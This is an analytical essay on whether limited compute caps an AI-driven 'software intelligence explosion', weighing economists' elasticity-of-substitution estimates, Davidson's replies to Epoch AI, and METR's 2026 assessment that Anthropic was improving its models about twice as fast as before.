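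The one-third figure looks doubtful, since Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A constant proportional error would not affect either estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over time would.

The second result stayed near or below zero in every check. The first was less stable. It was 2.30 for DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, and 1.49 for the years since 2020, with a standard error of 0.67. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. They call this qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling on the pace of research. With equal weights, the ceiling would be about 325 times today's pace, but the estimate is uncertain enough that σ could still be 1.

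Neither estimate can show what would happen if AI systems became better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Better prediction may be the most important way thought could replace compute, but it would raise x, which the method holds fixed.

### Why the elasticity matters for acceleration

A ceiling limits how fast research can go. The elasticity also affects whether research keeps speeding up as better AI systems do more of it. Whitfill and Wu write the growth of algorithm quality, A, as

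growth of A per year = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort, given by the production function, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how earlier discoveries affect the search for new ones. As discoveries accumulate, a given percentage improvement gets harder to find if φ is below 1 and easier if φ is above 1. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

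Suppose AI systems can fully replace human researchers and the number of chips is fixed. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more automated researchers. Progress becomes faster and faster without limit only under these conditions:

| Elasticity | Condition |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − α) × λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

With φ = 0.4, λ = 0.7 and equal weights, the sum is 1.1 if σ is above 1, so progress accelerates. If σ equals 1, the sum is 0.75 and progress slows. If σ is below 1, only φ counts, and 0.4 is far below the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible because human researchers alone would then produce runaway progress.

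### Epoch's case for a low ceiling and Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson responded to the case for a compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He quotes Epoch AI, which conceded that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research but said that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often complements. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that a value this low would end any acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold.

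Davidson couldn't tell how Epoch AI had derived the tenfold figure, but the CES formula gives a similar result. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 (ρ of about −0.43) puts the ceiling at about five times today's pace. He had heard that estimates of ρ across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

A fivefold speed-up would still be dramatic. But Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a gain of at least 100,000 times in effective training compute in under a year, without new hardware. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency now improves threefold a year, such a gain would take about 10.5 years at today's pace (3^10.5 is about 100,000). To fit it into one year, research would have to average at least 10.5 times today's pace, and more if ideas get harder to find. That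 is impossible if the ceiling on the speed-up is 5.7, and if the ceiling is 32 it takes about 1,000 times as much thought. The two sides thus disagree over a fairly narrow range of σ, and the explosion becomes possible only above a σ of about 0.77.

Davidson's first objection is that the economic estimates have to be extrapolated far beyond their data. Studies of factories typically compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, while automated research could raise the ratio of thought to compute by a factor of thousands. Nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust Epoch AI's number, but the true ceiling could be lower than the formula suggests as well as higher.

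He also notes that long-run estimates of ρ tend to be higher, and that Cobb-Douglas describes long-run growth well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms at first can't make good use of many extra workers, but later invent methods that make good use of them. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they have to test the new methods by running experiments, because thinking faster would not shorten the runs.

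Davidson argues that thought could in principle replace compute entirely, because AI systems could do an experiment's arithmetic in their reasoning instead of running the experiment. He agrees that this isn't practical. The reasoning would also run on chips, and a model that uses a trillion parameters performs about two trillion FLOP to produce one token.

Another objection is that factory studies count workers but don't measure what happens when workers become cleverer or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, no amount of thought could achieve that, so either the guess is too high or the economists' estimate is too low for AI research, and the survey is too small to show which.

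Davidson makes a similar argument about the ceiling. He finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He argues that unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of software, whereas a washing-machine factory offers few such opportunities. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Some of these savings are also limited. For example, a laboratory that uses its chips at 40% of their top speed can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from using them better.

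### Whether better algorithms also supply more experiments

Davidson's next argument changes the calculation more than any value of ρ does. Researchers need compute only to run experiments, so if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* makes the same point, noting that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

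If better algorithms increase the supply of automated researchers and of experiments in the same proportion, research effort grows in that proportion too. The elasticity then doesn't matter, because neither input becomes scarce relative to the other, and the condition φ + λ > 1 would apply in every row of the table of conditions. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a less favourable case, in which thought grows with the quality of software but experiment compute stays constant.

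Sceptics can reply that laboratories need experiments close to frontier scale. Better algorithms improve the largest training run as much as they improve the experiments, so the number of experiments of comparable size stays the same. Whitfill and Wu assume this in their second estimate.

Davidson answers with the objection that Josephson reported, that algorithms kept improving even as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Laboratories were also hiring quickly, so extra thought may have made up for the missing experiments, but that would also be substitution of thought for compute. The history is therefore evidence against an elasticity of zero, but it is consistent with many values between zero and 1.

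There is also evidence that progress has leaned on growing compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in main training runs improved 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. They illustrate the danger with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the laboratory gets more chips, however good its algorithms become.

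The estimate may reflect which methods researchers looked for more than which methods exist. Laboratories with rapidly growing compute had good reason to develop methods that work best on large models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. According to a reply to Josephson, three of the largest advances were first found with only about 10¹⁹ FLOP each.

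Davidson seems to give the most weight to the argument that a laboratory needs only one good route to better AI. Under CES, the weakest link limits overall progress. But researchers might get far by improving the software around a model, or by having models generate better training data, even if progress on the main training runs is slow. They would choose whichever route depends least on compute.

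Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce only a short burst of progress. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the training compute, Amdahl's formula limits the gain to a factor of two. Progress can continue past that limit only if the improved process can replace the other one.

Overall, Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 and gives a software intelligence explosion, as he defines it, a 10 to 40% chance. He expects compute to matter little until thought has grown by several powers of ten. The table of ceilings suggests it could matter sooner, because with 1,000 times as much thought, research is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

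### Three kinds of compute

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists including Whitfill, Wu and Trammell, distinguish experiment compute from inference compute, which runs the automated researchers, and from training compute, which turns better algorithms into a more capable model. Much of this debate treats the three as one, but a laboratory could have plenty of one kind and still be short of another.

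They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. Their condition multiplies three responses around the loop from better algorithms to better models and back:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both are assumed to grow about threefold a year, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The index rises by about 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency. For the product of the three responses to exceed 1, the response of research effort to capability must exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher would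 therefore have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers roughly no benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and ln 4 / 16 is 0.087. Meeting the threshold would have required about an 11-fold gain over those 16 points. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

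Their conclusion could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes only the human part of the work. If the amount of thought quadrupled while experiment compute stayed fixed, then with equal weights and ρ = −0.2 research would go only 1.9 times as fast, which is 4% per point.

On the other hand, one estimate they list is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of development. If so, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below the 9%. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

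Cunningham and colleagues also describe a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars, while people continued to gain about 1% for every $2,500. The agents' results came from a single run, but they suggest that extra inference compute can stop helping long before experiments become the limit, as in the NeurIPS study, where agents left much of their budget unspent.

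*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, looks more closely at inference compute. In its model, AI can speed up research by improving in capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, the amount of that work a given number of chips can produce. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks, leaving fewer automated researchers for each one. Research keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

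The paper compares each with the growth of research staff. A value above 1 means that doubling the total research done so far more than doubles what the next round has to work with. The central estimates are

efficiency: 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability: 3.45

The numbers in the efficiency ratio are yearly growth rates on a logarithmic scale. The ratio barely meets its condition, and its plausible range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, which drew each input from a range of published values. According to the paper, this share should not be read as a probability. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

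The model's own elasticity, set at 0.61, measures how easily one research task can replace another, not how easily thought can replace compute. The model leaves out experiment compute, so a laboratory could meet both conditions and still have too few chips to test its ideas. Adding a requirement for experiment compute would probably lower the 49%.

### Measuring the elasticity directly

All these estimates infer the elasticity from budgets, prices or other industries. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve on them.

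The direct way to measure how far labour can replace experiment compute is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but note that it would be expensive. Varying the number of AI agents instead of people would cost less. The cheapest option is for laboratories to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

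Economists would probably learn little about the ceiling from the survey, because doubling the number of researchers is too small a change. With equal weights, it would speed up work by 38% at ρ = −0.4, 40% at ρ = −0.2 and 41% at ρ = 0, and no manager can guess accurately enough to distinguish these. With 100 times as much thought, work would be 3.9, 6 and 10 times as fast, respectively, and a well-run experiment could detect those differences. A laboratory can't hire 100 times as many people for a month, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents.

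The experiment would also have to settle which of Whitfill and Wu's two definitions is better. Teams could work on the same training problem with different budgets for agents and chips, and the final models their improvements have to work on would range widely in size. The frontier-experiment definition would be right if the compute teams needed grew in proportion to the size of the final model, while raw compute would be the better measure if small runs were enough at every size.

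The large models make this expensive. A run with 1% of the compute of the 145-day run described earlier would take about 3.5 million chip-hours, or roughly $10 million at $3 an hour, and a proper comparison might need dozens of runs. At 0.01% of the compute, each run would cost about $100,000, but researchers would have to assume that the results hold for runs 10,000 times larger.

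## How fast Anthropic's research moved in 2026

Nobody has yet run those experiments at a frontier laboratory, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast one was improving its models. Most of the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving them about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and a program or another model can grade the result.

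METR had thought a marked speed-up would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment. A doubling is therefore evidence against the view that compute already holds research close to its old pace. The strength of this evidence depends on what METR measured and how Anthropic's compute changed in the meantime.

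### What METR could see and publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. It relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores because it did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out.

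Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR on the part that matters most for the question of compute. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether a finding depended on it.

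Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Full publication might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

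### How METR measured the acceleration

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before.

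The scores of the public models alone, thezvi notes, could also fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, with progress at the old rate before and after. One unusually good model would explain such a jump, but faster research should keep the scores rising faster. Including the newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. It also raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

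The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger problem is that the index has no natural unit. Plutonium can be measured in kilograms, but the size of a point on the index depends on how far apart the scale places easy and hard tasks. If it spreads the hard tasks further apart, solving them earns more points and recent progress looks faster. METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and got estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

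The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later growth look faster, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the recent rate is right and only the baseline is wrong, the earlier rate would have to be about 36% higher to account for the drop.

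METR also warns that the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, which are the ones AI agents do best. The agents in the NeurIPS study were much worse at choosing what to investigate. But METR says its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated how fast models' real-world effects were growing. A figure of about 2 is a reasonable central guess, but the index is also consistent with a much smaller one.

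### What made Anthropic faster

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

If the 80% figure is right, AI accounted for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

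Most of this came from AI systems helping people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Brinsa relates one researcher's account that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. For those experiments, at least, writing the code had been the slowest step. The chips for the extra runs must have been available, or the runs must have been small enough not to need many.

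Faster coding can also make running the experiment the slowest step. Suppose an experiment takes 12 hours to code and 6 hours to run. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the total falls from 18 hours to 7, a speed-up of about 2.6 times. The run now takes six of the seven hours, and even instant coding would raise the speed-up only to 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But training compute could still have been growing at its old rate, and METR's statement does not cover compute used for experiments. Training, research and internal use also took a larger share of Anthropic's compute in early 2026 than a year before, so some of the acceleration may have come from having more chips for experiments.

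### How much of the old schedule could have stayed slow

Amdahl's formula turns the speed-up into a limit on how much of the work can have stayed slow. Suppose some steps of Anthropic's research take as long as they used to, while AI has made all the others faster. The unchanged steps alone must fit into the new, shorter schedule, so their share of the old one was at most

p = 1 / 1.9 = 0.53

Everything that AI did not speed up, including long training runs and waiting for experiments, therefore took at most about 53% of the time research took before the speedup. In the hypothetical weapons project, production and testing took 83% of the time, so no improvement in design could have made the project 1.9 times as fast.

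The 53% is an upper limit because it assumes that the faster steps now take no time. If they still take some time, the unchanged steps must have taken less than 53%. The table shows the limit for three possible speed-ups. It also shows the highest speed-up Anthropic could ever reach if AI had made the other steps 4 or 12 times as fast so far. Both figures come from surveys of its staff.

| Speed-up so far | Largest share that stayed slow | Ceiling if other steps are 4 times as fast | Ceiling if other steps are 12 times as fast |
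|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 77% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 53% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 33% | 9 | 3.7 |

For a given company-wide speedup, larger personal gains imply a lower maximum speedup for the company. If people do their own work 12 times as fast but the company moves only 1.9 times as fast, then about 48% of the old schedule has not sped up. Anthropic would already be close to its maximum speedup of about 2.1 times. The most enthusiastic reports from Anthropic's staff would then be evidence for a bottleneck. The bottleneck need not be compute, since meetings, decisions and checking AI-written code also take time.

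The economists' formula leaves the same uncertainty. It can be applied with equal weights on thought and experiment compute, and a fixed supply of compute. If four times as much thought made research 1.9 times as fast, the elasticity of substitution is 0.83, and more thought alone could speed research up to at most 32 times the old pace. If the same speed-up took 12 times as much thought, the elasticity is about 0.52 and the limit is about 2.1 times the old pace. METR's result can't settle the argument over the elasticity unless someone also measures how much useful thought Anthropic has gained.

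All these ceilings assume that compute stayed fixed, and it did not. Growing training compute raises benchmark scores even when research does not speed up. Suppose compute and better methods each supplied half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025, and that compute has kept supplying the same amount each year since. The contribution of better methods, x, must then have grown by more than the total:

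0.5 + 0.5 × x = 1.9

x = 2.8

On that assumption, research on methods became 2.8 times as fast, and the share of its schedule that could have stayed slow is about 36% rather than 53%. But if Anthropic also had more chips for experiments, the extra chips could have shortened some of the waiting that the formula treats as unchanged. The acceleration therefore doesn't show how fast Anthropic's research would go if its supply of chips stopped growing.

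### The search for bottlenecks

METR "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would prevent further progress in capabilities over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. METR is not confident in its current assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

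A shortage of experiment compute could still set the pace of research without preventing progress, just as Hanford's output limited how fast the United States could build plutonium bombs after July 1945 without stopping production. The finding also covers only 12 months, and Anthropic's compute purchases take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Anthropic had therefore already ordered much of the hardware it would use in that period, and a shortage could still appear later.

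METR nevertheless sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further, because it found neither clear bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns. This is a reasonable warning, but failing to find a bottleneck is only weak evidence that there is none, especially when METR expects it may have missed something important.

The dates of Anthropic's internal training runs give some idea of how often it gets large-scale results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. The average gap between completions was between two weeks and two months, depending on the exact days.

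Those gaps are not the turnaround time. If each model needed a separate 145-day run, the runs must have overlapped, and later runs could have made only limited use of lessons from earlier ones. Anthropic may instead have used shorter runs, or continued training from the same earlier model. Its public dates are not enough to tell which of these happened.

The finished models could still help with the next round of research before the public knew about them. Anyone who tracked only product launches would have missed some of these steps, so METR recorded the date when most Anthropic employees could first use each model.

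### Anthropic's own estimates

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. It said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. The Decoder reports that in a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

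Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the eightfold rise in code still implies a large gain. He assumed that each line was as good as the code people wrote before 2025, and no wordier. On that assumption, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total effective output under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him. His conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about quality, because eight times as many lines could include a lot of code that people would not previously have bothered to write.

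By October, Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence.

METR had reason to be cautious. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial from early 2025 in which software developers felt faster with AI but took 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about productivity in late 2026, but it shows that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

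Anthropic's estimates for the whole company are much closer to METR's. Brinsa describes two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

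The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but the number affected how Anthropic described its risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, and also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The agreement between the two estimates would be stronger evidence if METR had gathered its own data. Both rely heavily on Anthropic's records, so a flaw in Anthropic's benchmark scores could affect both. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, drew on METR's own evaluations of public models. They describe the relevant capabilities as improving quickly but getting harder to measure. Such evaluations show what a model can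 do, but estimating how much it speeds up a laboratory's work takes a further step.

OpenAI's public statements are harder to compare. It has said that it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. That is a goal for the model's abilities, whereas METR estimated how fast Anthropic was already progressing. OpenAI also gives its internal coding models a fast-growing share of its research compute, which shows how much more it uses them but not how much faster its overall research is going.

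thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Even if that happens, progress may not speed up in proportion, because the experiments would still take time to run.
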